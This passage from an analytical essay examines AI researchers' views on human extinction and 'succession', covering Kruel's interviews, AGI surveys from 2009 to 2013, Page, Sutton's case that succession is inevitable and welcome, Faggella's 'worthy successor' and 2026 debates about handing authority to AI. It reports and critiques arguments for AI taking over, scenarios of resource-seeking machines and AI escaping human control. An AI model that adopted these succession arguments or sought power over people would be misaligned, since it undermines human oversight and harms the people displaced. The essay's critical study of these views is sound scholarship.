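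The interviewees who were building AGI had more at stake in the question. Pei Wang was trying to build general-purpose AI and thought there was an even chance of success by 2030. He refused to give a probability of extinction because he thought any number would be meaningless. He accepted that AI could lead to human extinction, but he said the same of physics, chemistry and biology, and asked whether people should have given up fire. He thought that we "probably have no real alternative" to taking the opportunity, which is close to claiming that AI development is inevitable.

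Wang also asked what would have happened if the Wright brothers had needed to prove an aeroplane safe before they built one, or if parents had to prove that a baby would be ethical. J. Storrs Hall, who had argued for an AI utopia against de Garis, independently compared the demand for a proof to banning births until somebody could show from a child's DNA that it would never sin. Both comparisons are effective against a demand for certainty but less so against ordinary caution, because the first aeroplanes endangered a pilot who had agreed to fly, and a badly behaved child grows up among adults who can restrain it. Wang thought an AI's behaviour would depend heavily on its experience, so people would have to educate it to be friendly.

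Hall thought extinction was unlikely, but he could imagine it happening if a military built an AI into a doomsday device and another military called its bluff. He thought the best defence was for the rest of the world to become as smart as possible as fast as possible. Like Goertzel's argument for hurrying, this works only if the extra intelligence goes mostly to people who won't build doomsday devices.

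Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, agreed with the Singularity Institute on nearly everything, but he didn't think safety was difficult. He expected human-level AI by about 2020, was nearly certain that it could quickly make itself vastly superhuman, and called research on safety "absolutely essential". He believed, however, that an AI with unstable motives would never become intelligent enough to be dangerous, and that a working AGI would need a design very close to human psychology.

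This prediction has done badly, though it is attractive because it would mean that dangerous projects fail by themselves. Companies have built very capable AI systems without drawing much on human psychology, and they still have trouble controlling them. Loosemore could say that none of these systems is yet what he meant by an AGI. His confidence depended entirely on the link between intelligence and stable motives, and without that link his other answers would put him among the most worried people Kruel interviewed.

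### Losing first place without dying out

Michael Dyer, a computer science professor who worked on language understanding, raised a milder possibility that Kruel's question about extinction left out, in which humans survive but no longer run the world. He set aside the chance of extinction and gave "100% for loss of dominance". Whether any humans survived, he said, would depend on whether "our robot masters" decided to keep some.

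He reasoned that any civilisation that avoids destroying itself will build artificial minds to travel between stars, because bodies evolve to suit one planet, the journeys take a very long time, and even a pleasant planet would have dangerous microbes. He was 99.99 percent sure that if a flying saucer landed on Earth, something artificial would step out. He thought humans are in charge on Earth because we understand language, and that machines would have to master it before they could dominate us.

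The argument shows that robots would make better astronauts than we do, but not that they will rule us. Dyer pointed out that people could shut down a robot factory as long as they controlled its energy and materials. He said the serious danger would come from robots that could set up and supply new factories on their own. It seems people could decide not to allow this, which doesn't fit very well with the figure of 100 percent. Dyer presumably thought somebody would eventually allow it, but he never said whether he minded.

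Peter Gacs, who worked on the theory of computation, put the chance of extinction near 1 percent. He thought humans might become irrelevant, meaning they would no longer lead the progress of the universe's "self-knowledge", and he added "whatever this means". He found some safety in this, because nobody would have much reason to eradicate irrelevant creatures, and he thought at least some people would find ways to survive.

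Gacs had invented a parable about the change almost forty years earlier. The United States and the Soviet Union go to war, and each government asks its computer what to do. The American computer recommends dropping the first bomb on the Pentagon, and the Soviet computer recommends the Kremlin. The Americans have enough common sense to ignore the advice, but the more disciplined Soviets obey. Because the advice was correct on both sides, the Soviets win the war, and machines rule from then on.

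He meant the story as a sped-up version of a slow process, in which people hand over one decision after another because whoever does so gains an advantage. At no point is there a separate AI that a government could regulate. He concluded that making AI provably friendly was impossible. His story illustrates well how humans could lose control without anyone choosing that outcome or any machine having it as a goal. But if the machines' advice is always correct and people obey it even when it means bombing their own capital, it is hard to see why the chance of extinction should be as low as 1 percent.

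### Staying at the helm

Some researchers took the danger seriously and wanted humans to remain in charge. Laurent Orseau, an AGI researcher who thought human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2032, called the problem "quite important". He doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe, and wrote that a provably friendly AI is a dead AI, just as a provably friendly human is a dead human. He suggested trying instead to prove that the chance of unfriendliness was below some very small ε, though he wasn't sure this was possible either.

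Even a small ε may be too large if there are many machines, as Schmidhuber expected. If 1,000 independent AIs each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning unfriendly, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

Whether one is enough for a disaster depends on how well the other 999 can contain it.

Orseau was more interested in power than in intelligence. He asked Kruel to imagine walking alone in the woods, five hours from the car, when a dirty, foul-smelling stranger starts poking and insulting him. The stranger won't go away and is too strong to fight. Kruel has a box in his pocket with a button that would make the stranger vanish painlessly, and nobody would ever know or miss him. Orseau guessed that most people would like to say they wouldn't press it but would be very tempted. He thought more of them would refuse if they had a gun instead of a button. He concluded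 that what we count as moral may depend on how much power we have.

In the story, humans would be the stranger and a powerful AI would have the button. Orseau still thought the risk of extinction would be low if people took it seriously, partly because humans could fight back and an AI would prefer a compromise to a risky war. This reason holds only while the AI is weak enough for a war to be risky, since an AI with something like the button would not need to compromise.

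Eray Ozkural, a computer scientist working on an AI design by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, went further and advised against building fully autonomous agents. He wanted machines that solve scientific problems on demand, with no goals of their own. He worried that an agent built only to learn as much as possible might absorb the solar system to satisfy its curiosity, and that even a kind agent might scan our species and archive it for later use. In a comment under his interview, he wrote that he would prefer humans to "remain at the helm". He could think of no reason to create an artificial person superior to him in every way, unless he had "elected to bow down to a superior species".

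Ozkural explicitly rejected succession while trying to build very powerful AI. One reader replied that the first mammals no doubt also wanted to stay in control, and that in a sense they did, although many of their descendants look nothing like them. The reader was probably right that people will change a great deal, but Ozkural objected to building a separate superior being, and the mammals didn't build us. The same reader raised a more practical difficulty, that machines often have to act faster than a human can approve each step. Orseau pointed out that a machine that only answers questions can't learn by itself and might take much longer to become useful.

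Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, also answered Kruel's questions. He considered AI the greatest existential risk and continued to work on it. This doesn't show whether he would have welcomed humanity's replacement by AI.

### Who said that replacement would be good

Donald Loveland, a retired professor known for his work on automated theorem proving, came closest among the people Kruel interviewed. He put the probability of eventual human extinction at 95 percent, "not just by bad AI, but just by generalized evolution". He expected AI to lead naturally to superior artificial minds, after which humans would evolve into artificial life or be replaced by it, depending on the speed of the change. He thought humans were safe from a takeover this century, though maybe not from other calamities.

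When Kruel asked about those other calamities, Loveland said he hoped we would be lucky enough to survive until we could "evolve into, or be taken over by, another type of intelligence". He was comparing a takeover with dying out earlier and leaving no successor. Many people who would hate to see machines replace humanity might also prefer the takeover, as Panickssery nearly does. But Loveland used the word "lucky" about a future in which machines take over, and Dyer and Gacs said nothing like that.

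Other answers concerned different outcomes, though they can look like support for posthuman succession. Paul Cohen of the University of Arizona called humans lazy, self-righteous squanderers of the planet while explaining why he feared that we would destroy ourselves before anybody built an intelligent machine. Loosemore expected some people to raise their own minds to the level of the AIs. Kruel also interviewed Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who sought a form of voluntary transformation in which minds could run on something other than a brain.

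It would be a mistake to infer from these interviews that AI researchers almost never held Schmidhuber's or Loveland's view. Suppose that five of the 37 people would have been glad to see a good successor replace humanity, and that each had a one in four chance of mentioning it without being asked. The chance that none of them would have mentioned it is

0.75⁵ ≈ 24 percent.

Kruel could have found out by adding one more question to his email.

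## Polls of AGI researchers, 2009 to 2012

Kruel interviewed researchers individually, but four small polls between 2009 and 2013 asked groups of people interested in AGI whether it would turn out well. Goertzel helped run two of the polls and Bostrom the other two, and both men had already taken sides in the argument.

### Goertzel's two polls

The first poll took place in Washington DC in March 2009, at the conference where de Garis debated Hall. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel questioned 21 participants, including six PhD students and a patent attorney (*How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, 2010). All but four were doing AI research.

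Each respondent estimated the probability that the first AGI to pass the Turing test, by holding a conversation well enough to seem human, would lead to a "negative-to-humanity outcome". Each gave three estimates: one if an open-source project built the machine, one if the US military did, and one if a private for-profit company did.

The answers varied widely. Four of the 21 respondents put the chance of a negative outcome above 60 percent no matter who built the AGI. Seventeen changed their estimate depending on who built it first. Some worried mainly about the AGI itself, and others about the people who would control it.

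The four high estimates would be most revealing if they came from people building AGI. But four of the 21 respondents weren't doing AI research, and Goertzel and his co-authors don't say whether those four gave the high estimates.

It is also unclear what respondents counted as negative. One expected AGI to eliminate almost all decently paid jobs, which a person could call negative without expecting anyone to die. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the questionnaire specified a "strongly" negative outcome, which reduces the ambiguity a little. The respondents weren't anonymous, so anyone who would have welcomed humanity's replacement had some reason not to say so.

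After the 2011 AGI conference, Goertzel and the writer James Barrat emailed participants two questions. Mills reports in *AGI-11 survey* that 60 of the more than 200 people who had registered answered. For one question, respondents marked as true or false the statement that AGI "(however I define it) will be a net positive event for humankind". About 85 percent, or roughly 51 people, chose "true".

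At least 140 people didn't reply. If there were exactly 200 registrants, the share who agreed could have been anywhere from about 25 to 95 percent, though neither extreme is likely.

A bigger problem is that the answer "true" covers very different opinions. Someone who sees an 80 percent chance of a golden age and a 20 percent chance of extinction can choose it, and so can someone who sees no danger. Mills says many respondents used the comment form to complain about the limited options. De Garis's audiences heard about the risk of extermination before they voted and split roughly evenly, so the wording may explain much of the difference in results.

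### Oxford, January 2011

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute held a conference on machine intelligence in Oxford in January 2011. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, collected 35 anonymous forms, a response rate of about 41 percent. They asked how positive or negative the "ultimate consequences" of creating machine intelligence at or beyond the human level were likely to be, and respondents divided their probability among five boxes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad/existential catastrophe".

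On average, respondents gave the most weight to extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Sandberg and Bostrom found that many individuals gave a lot of weight to both, so the averages did not simply reflect a split between optimists and pessimists. These people neither dismissed the Singularity Institute's warning nor accepted that disaster was the normal result of building AGI. More evidence about the danger could have changed their views substantially in either direction.

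People who thought an open-source project was likely to get there first also tended to give more weight to an extremely good outcome (correlation 0.64). Optimists may just like open source, so this doesn't show that open projects such as OpenCog are safer. Sandberg and Bostrom found no significant differences between professions, but their sample had eight people from AI and robotics and six from philosophy, so they could easily have missed a fairly large one. They advised readers to take the results with "a large grain of salt".

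### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom ran a larger poll between November 2012 and May 2013. They invited about 550 people in four groups, and 170 replied:

- 72 of the 111 people at the AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012;
- 29 of the 100 most-cited living authors in AI;
- 43 of the 88 people at a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organised in Thessaloniki;
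- 26 of the roughly 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence.

They asked everyone to assume that a machine would one day be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The question was then, "How positive or negative would be overall impact on humanity, in the long run?" Respondents again divided 100 percent among five options. The group averages, in percent, were:

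| Impact on humanity | AGI conferences | Most-cited authors | Philosophy and theory | Greek association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 28 | 20 | 17 | 31 |
| On balance good | 25 | 40 | 24 | 30 |
| More or less neutral | 12 | 19 | 23 | 20 |
| On balance bad | 12 | 13 | 17 | 13 |
| Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | 24 | 8 | 18 | 6 |

The AGI group gave existential catastrophe three times the probability that the most-cited authors did. They also gave the best outcome a higher probability, and put 52 percent on the two extremes combined, compared with 28 percent among the most-cited authors. This is partly because they expected more dramatic change. Their median estimate of the chance that machines would greatly surpass humans within 30 years of reaching the human level was 90 percent, compared with 50 percent among the most-cited authors.

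But the AGI group was also more pessimistic about how dramatic change would turn out. They gave catastrophe 24 of the 52 percentage points they assigned to the two extreme outcomes, or about 46 percent. The most-cited authors gave it 8 of 28, or about 29 percent.

The group's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 24 percent, much higher than it should have been if AGI builders had carried on simply because they thought catastrophe was unlikely. But the average doesn't show what a typical member thought. It would also be 24 percent if 18 of the 72 had answered 96 percent and the other 54, three quarters of the group, had answered zero. Müller and Bostrom's paper gives medians for its other forecasts but only means for this question.

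The figure for the most-cited authors is even less reliable. With 29 respondents, one person certain of catastrophe adds more than 3 points to the average, so two or three such people could account for the whole 8 percent. Müller and Bostrom personally emailed 17 of the authors who hadn't replied to urge them to take part, but got only two more answers.

The survey's overall estimate, a 31 percent chance that the impact would be bad or extremely bad, depends heavily on who replied. People from the AGI and Thessaloniki conferences made up about two thirds of the respondents. Among the Greek researchers and most-cited authors alone, the figure would be about 20 percent.

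### Who went to the Oxford meetings

Müller (2014) reports in *Risks of general artificial intelligence* that most people at the Oxford AGI conference also went to the companion event on the risks of AGI. Müller and Bostrom organised that event, and Goertzel describes himself as a co-organiser. One sponsor was called Saving Homo Sapiens.

Steve Omohundro gave a keynote talk and argued in his paper for the event that a machine built only to win at chess might break into computers and rob banks to get more resources. Müller dropped the word "impacts" from the title of the published volume because so many of the submissions concerned risks. About ten days after the meetings, Müller and Bostrom sent out their questionnaire, with a note that Bostrom would use the answers in his book on superintelligence.

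This could have raised the 24 percent, because the event may have attracted people who were already worried and the talks may have worried others.

Only seven of the 111 people had come solely for the event on risks. Even if all seven replied and were certain of catastrophe, the other 65 respondents would have averaged

(72 × 24 − 7 × 100) ÷ 65 ≈ 16 percent,

which is still twice the most-cited authors' figure. But people who study AI risk for a living could have registered for both meetings, and this calculation wouldn't remove them.

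Nobody polled the group before the talks, so there is no way to measure how many minds the speakers changed. The Thessaloniki group answered more than a year after their conference and still averaged 18 percent, so a group can give a high figure without having just heard alarming talks. Even if the talks did change people's minds, they didn't necessarily distort the results, because people who had just spent two days on the arguments may have given better-informed answers than a famous researcher who had never considered them.

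### Where to put a welcome successor

David Davenport, one of Müller and Bostrom's respondents, held almost exactly the view that the polls could not measure. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a collection of respondents' remarks, Davenport wrote that humans and machines might live together harmoniously, but that the machines would more likely replace humanity. Davenport thought this was "probably a good thing" and compared it to the step from Neanderthals to *Homo sapiens*, but also called it difficult to decide whether the machines would be good or bad for mankind. The comment doesn't show how Davenport answered the questionnaire.

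Suppose a respondent is 80 percent sure that posthuman minds will replace humans, and is glad about it. If "humanity" means only biological humans, the 80 percent belongs in the last box, because the impact on them is about as bad as it could be. It belongs in the first box if "humanity" includes what Moravec might have called our "mind children". Someone who thought the successors' gains roughly cancelled the humans' losses could reasonably choose "neutral".

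The answer "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" combines two judgments that a respondent might separate. By Bostrom's definition, humanity's replacement by flourishing minds from Earth isn't an existential catastrophe. A respondent who knew this might believe that the outcome would be extremely bad for humans but not choose that answer, and none of the other four options would fit that opinion either.

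Even a few such people would change what the averages mean. If ten of the 72 AGI respondents held this view, their 80 percent would contribute

10 × 80 ÷ 72 ≈ 11 points

to whichever box they chose. If they chose the last one, almost half of the 24 percent for catastrophe would come from people who welcomed the outcome. If they chose the first, those 11 points would be part of the 28 percent for "extremely good", and a reader would take them for optimism about human survival.

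This confusion was especially likely in the AGI group. When asked which kinds of research might contribute most to human-level machines, 46 percent of them included whole brain emulation, also called uploading, compared with none of the most-cited authors. If the first such machine is a copy of somebody's mind, it isn't obvious whether its success counts as a success for humanity.

The AI researcher Richard Sutton objected that the question assumed a single "impact on humanity", when people have very different senses of good and bad, and that it didn't specify what the future with AI should be compared with. Both complaints seem fair. Bill Hibbard, for example, feared that a small group would use AI to dominate everyone else, which would be very good for that group. Loveland, who hoped for a takeover, was comparing it with dying out sooner.

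About 70 people left comments, and only Davenport clearly welcomed humanity's replacement. That doesn't show the view was rare, because Müller and Bostrom had invited comments on anything, and most people wrote about definitions, timing or research methods.

Goertzel's two polls had the same weakness, since they also asked about outcomes for "humanity" or "humankind". Sandberg and Bostrom did not specify who the consequences would be good for, so a Cosmist could readily have chosen "extremely good". But readers of the totals could not have told that Cosmist from someone who expected humans to flourish.

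Separate questions about what people expected and how they felt about it would have been better. The AI researcher Donald Michie had asked the first kind of question in the early 1970s, in a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that Müller and Bostrom describe. He asked about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. People can estimate the chance of a takeover whether or not they would mind one, although the word "risk" implies that it would be bad.

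Recent surveys are much larger but still leave out whether it would be bad if good successors replaced us. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), and none of the questions they report on AI's impact covers this. They asked about the long-run impact on humanity and labelled the worst outcome "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", to which respondents gave a median probability of 5 percent and a mean of 9 percent. They also asked some respondents directly for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the medians were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. Someone who would welcome successors can answer the direct question honestly, but the label in the first question assumes that extinction is extremely bad.

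## Larry Page, Richard Sutton and the case for succession since 2013

None of the polls included a question on whether it would be bad for good successors to replace humanity. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly thought it wouldn't be. Elon Musk has often said that when he worried during an argument that machines might replace humans, Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone prejudiced in favour of his own species.

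### The argument between Page and Musk

Accounts differ on the date of the argument. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places it at Musk's birthday party in 2013, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. The *New York Times* placed it in 2015, at a three-day celebration of Musk's 44th birthday in Napa Valley, according to IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist' Who Prefers Humans*. In the *Times* version, Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources until the best won. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk also gave the year as 2015 when he testified in April 2026 at his trial against OpenAI. The two men argued about AI more than once, so both dates could be right.

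Musk is the main source for the story of his quarrel with Page, and he has reasons to tell it. He told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that Page wanted to create a "digital god" as soon as possible (Fortune, 2023). He uses the quarrel to explain why he helped found OpenAI, but OpenAI's lawyer told the jury at the trial that Musk had simply lost a power struggle.

The physicist Max Tegmark also heard Musk and Page argue and described it in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, so Musk isn't the only source for the story. Tegmark wrote that Page thought digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and would almost certainly turn out well if people let digital minds be free. Tegmark wasn't a neutral witness, because Musk had funded his institute. None of these accounts comes from Page.

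If the accounts of his views are accurate, Page thought that preferring humans to digital minds was a prejudice, which is a claim about value. But he also expected humans to merge with the machines and the result to be good, so the accounts don't show that he would have accepted everyone's death.

### Sutton's four premises

Richard Sutton is a much better source on this view because he has explained it himself. He is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards, and won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab, which aims to build a mind that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain.

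In slides from the mid-2010s, Sutton, in *Creating Human-level AI*, asked whether human-level AI was inevitable. He answered no, because people might destroy themselves first, and put the chance at about 90 percent. By September 2025 he was more confident. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable", and gave four premises:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people don't agree about how to run the world.
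2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four. They are plausible, but Sutton called them "sure to happen", and small doubts add up. Someone who gave each premise a 90 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole argument

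0.9⁴ ≈ 66 percent.

The first premise is true today, but it doesn't follow that nobody can restrain AI. Countries that agreed on little else phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI would be harder to restrain because it is worth far more money. Sutton made this point in his slides, writing that too much value was at stake and there were too many independent actors.

But Sutton also wants the first premise to stay true. In the abstract of his February 2026 talk *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026), he wrote that people should avoid centralised control based on fear and seek decentralised cooperation. He predicts that nobody will coordinate a halt, and he encourages people not to. He may be right on both counts, but if people take his advice, they will have partly chosen succession.

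The fourth premise is the least certain. The cleverest people don't run most countries, and Sutton himself told Patel that most of humanity has no influence over who controls the atom bombs. The premise is more convincing when the gap in intelligence is very large, as it is between humans and chimpanzees. Even then, a machine has to want resources or be in a position to use them. The best chess programs have been far better than any human for years and haven't acquired any resources. Sutton could answer that he means agents with goals of their own, which he is trying to build.

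His conclusion is also broad enough to cover both a world in which people gradually enhance their own brains and one in which machines kill everyone. Most people would consider that difference more important than whether either world counts as succession.

### From inevitable to welcome

Sutton recognises this. Straight after giving Patel the four premises, he said that the outcome could be good, less good or bad, and that he was asking "how we should feel about it". The premises support only his claim that succession is inevitable, so he needs other reasons for his view that people should feel positive about it.

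One reason Sutton gives is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so building one would be a great success for science and the humanities. Another comes from what he calls the point of view of the universe. He describes four great stages, in which dust forms stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life gives rise to designed entities. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Designed minds could be understood, changed and improved, and could design others. He thinks people should be proud to have started this.

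His own approach to AI makes the contrast less clear. In the slides, he distinguished designing a mind directly from what he called meta-design, in which engineers choose only general principles and let computation and data determine the rest. He thought meta-design had worked better in the long run. An engineer who succeeded through meta-design would understand the learning method but not necessarily the mind it produced, much as parents can have a child without knowing how the child's brain works.

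In the 2026 abstract, Sutton wrote that people can view AI as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced" with courage and pride. Inevitability alone doesn't justify that conclusion. The Sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable, and nobody thinks we should be proud of that. If something is inevitable, fighting it may be a waste of effort, but welcoming it makes sense only if we also believe it is good.

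Inevitability doesn't even make effort pointless here, because the inevitable part is only that some kind of succession happens. Suppose succession is certain, a good version is worth 1 and a bad version is worth 0. If careful work raises the chance of the good version from 50 to 60 percent, it adds

(0.6 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.1

to the expected value, even though nobody could have prevented succession.

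Patel made a similar objection, saying that the Nazis were human and we would still worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis. He added that someone unhappy with the tsar in 1900s Russia should have asked what kind of change was coming before supporting it. Sutton replied that he was open to change because he thought the present situation was "pretty bad", and that people should not feel entitled to a good future just because they were here first. He thought it was "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants, and better to concentrate on one's own family and goals.

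This modesty has some appeal, but it is an odd argument for building superintelligence. Anyone who thinks nobody should impose a future on everyone else has at least as much reason to object to the people building the machines as to the people trying to restrain them. Sutton could correctly reply that many independent builders don't impose any single plan, but people who wanted no superintelligence would still have to live with the result.

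Sutton also said we can choose to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to be horrified because they aren't us. Moravec and Minsky had already compared AIs to offspring. Calling the machines offspring won't affect how they treat people, however.

### How Sutton differs from the *Manifesto*

Sutton asks much less of successors than Goertzel, who wanted them to have joy, growth and choice. When Patel suggested giving AIs good values, as parents try to do with their children, Sutton asked whether there were any universal values that everyone could agree on. He had made a similar argument at a Toronto conference in 2023. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton thought it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and asked who should have the authority to define an AI's goals.

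Patel's good answer was that people teach their children to be honest without first settling what morality is. People who disagree about the best future can still agree that some futures are terrible. Sutton's four stages don't help identify the terrible ones, because Bostrom's society of clever machines with nobody conscious in it would also be a world of designed entities, as would a galaxy full of paperclip factories.

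Sutton's view of consent sounds close to Goertzel's. He told Patel that if there is change, "we want it to be voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this very important. An inevitable change could hardly be voluntary for someone who doesn't want it. Perhaps he meant that each person could choose whether to use the technology, even though nobody could choose whether the world changed. People can refuse to own a smartphone, for example, but banks and car parks increasingly assume they have one.

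Goertzel offered people who wanted to stay human a conditional right to do so. In his slides, Sutton wrote that "conventional humans will be less important", that the first step was to "lose your sense of entitlement", and that the second was to include AIs in our circle of empathy. He wanted social, legal, political and cultural arrangements to ensure that sharing power worked out well, but he didn't say what they should guarantee to conventional humans.

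Sutton doesn't seem to expect violent replacement if people treat the machines well. He thinks the danger comes largely from trying to control them. In his slides, he defines a slave as someone who works for another against their will, and warns that if we make superintelligent slaves, "we will have super-intelligent adversaries". In Toronto he suggested treating some AIs, though not self-driving cars, more like citizens than tools. According to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he said at a conference in September 2025 that fear of AI was exaggerated and was being stoked by organisations and people who benefit from it.

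By his own definition, though, a machine that wants to help people isn't a slave. His argument is a good reason to avoid building machines that resent their work. But the Singularity Institute hoped to shape what machines want in the first place, and his argument gives no reason to avoid that. Freeing a machine that doesn't care about people wouldn't make it safe, because it would still compete with us for resources and, according to Sutton's fourth premise, it would win.

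Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president who shared the stage with Sutton in Toronto, was more reassuring, saying there were "virtually zero instances" in the historical record of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed. But humans have wiped out many species, including the dodo and the great auk, mostly as a side effect of seeking food, feathers and land. Critics of AGI fear that kind of indifference.

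Sutton holds that succession is inevitable, that violence is avoidable, and that the arrival of designed minds is good in itself. He gave Patel no odds for a violent takeover. If he came to think one was likely, his stated commitment to voluntary change would give him a reason to oppose it, but his admiration for the age of design would not.

### The "worthy successor"

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella thinks people should build advanced AI in order to create a mind so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer" to let it, and not humanity, decide what becomes of life. Sutton's argument lacks this condition. A June 2025 *Wired* report, reprinted in part by the Center for Genetics and Society, describes a symposium Faggella held in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge.

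On this view, whether to accept a successor depends on what the machine is like. Anyone who holds it should oppose an unworthy successor, and should want AGI companies to slow down if they can't tell whether a successor would be worthy. Faggella can agree with Yudkowsky that a successor could be worthless and still think a good one should take over.

The word "you" in the definition leaves open whose preference counts. Faggella may gladly prefer a machine that his neighbour considers a disaster. The definition also relies on people's judgement of something much cleverer than they are. A very persuasive machine could get them to prefer it without being wise, so their approval would be better evidence if they gave it before the machine could argue its case.

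The blogger Scott Alexander, who discussed the Page and Musk dispute in *Should The Future Be Human?*, gave more specific conditions that people could at least investigate one at a time. He wanted successors to be conscious, to exist as distinct individuals, and to have art, philosophy and curiosity. He thought AI seemed on track to produce individuals, since millions of copies of a model can run separately, but he wasn't sure a society of copies would be more like a nation than a hive mind. He was also unsure about consciousness, because in humans it seems closely linked to brain waves, and existing AIs have nothing like them.

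Faggella has also interviewed AI researchers for a podcast series about worthy successors. Sutton, then at the AGI company Keen Technologies, appeared in August 2024 in The Trajectory's *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place* (2024). The episode's title matches what he later told Patel about how little influence most people have. Richard Ngo, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, discussed possible good futures with Faggella in *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*.

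Not everyone who accepts Faggella's invitations is a supporter. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that former congressman Brad Carson told a Worthy Successor symposium he wanted AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing".

### Explaining the view and accusing its holders

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit tries to explain why successionism, the view that AI should succeed us, spreads. Kulveit argues that people who work on AI while believing it could be catastrophic are uncomfortable, and would like a story in which they are heroes on the right side of history and the future will be good. Ideas that provide such a story spread more easily among them, and the pressure to adopt one grows as AGI gets closer. The most common results are familiar justifications, such as "it's better if the good guys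 develop AGI" or the belief that the risk isn't very high, while successionism is rarer.

Kulveit's account doesn't show that successionism is false, since people can believe something true for a bad reason. It applies just as well to a safety researcher who takes a job at an AI company to keep an eye on it. It also doesn't fit everyone. De Garis chose the Cosmists and kept having nightmares about it, so the view didn't relieve much of his discomfort. Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, long before anybody was accusing AI researchers of planning to kill everyone. But Kulveit is trying to explain why the view is spreading now, and the ideas could easily have come from old books.

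The account does give builders a reason to check their own thinking. A researcher who concludes that human extinction would be fine, shortly after concluding that their own work might cause it, should be suspicious of the timing. Sutton also has a theory about motives, that people who benefit from fear of AI are encouraging it, but we can't determine what a world of machines would be worth from either theory.

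Émile Torres makes a more serious accusation, that much of Silicon Valley favours human extinction. In an essay for Tech Policy Press, Torres calls this "digital eugenics" and describes two versions. In one, people replace our species by uploading themselves, and in the other they build separate AIs to replace it. Torres thinks the first is incoherent because a self can't be duplicated. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (October 2026), Torres objects to the word "successionism" because it describes only the second version. Torres argues that many people who reject that version still want posthumans to take over from our species, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves.

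Torres is right that an AI can serve its makers faithfully and still be bad for everyone else. If a company's founders want to become posthuman, a machine that does what they want won't necessarily protect people who want to stay human. But the phrase "favouring extinction" covers people with very different views. Someone who hopes to upload, but wants others to be able to stay human, doesn't favour anybody's death. Torres's objection applies to that person only if staying human would become impossible in practice, which is a prediction about power and competition.

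Musk shows how hard these labels are to apply. He says he quarrelled with Page in defence of humanity, but on 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software, so Musk was describing humanity as the start-up program for something else. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who took the post to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. That is a natural reading, although a bootloader stays on the computer after it has done its job, and Musk didn't say that humans should disappear.

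### What AI companies said in 2025 and 2026

By late 2026, people at the leading AI companies were arguing publicly about "handover", or letting AI systems make society's main decisions. Even if nobody dies, this is a form of succession, because humans would live under superior minds.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard in October that the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people agreed because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they thought it was good. Ball urged his listeners to reject the consensus. He published the lecture the next month as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), noting that he was speaking for himself and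 not for OpenAI.

Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, recounts a conversation that fits Ball's description. An unnamed builder at a large AI company said that rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that nobody could now stop superintelligence and he saw no other option for humanity. He thought such rule was still much better than his greatest fear, "which is that we might all die". He accepted much of the old warning but kept building, so he resembles the third builder in the opening example, whose position depends on his own work making no difference.

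Mills (2026) wrote in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, for Axios, that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reasoned that if an AI is demonstrably better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, it would be irrational to refuse. Mills relied on unnamed sources for this, but also quoted public remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February 2026, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

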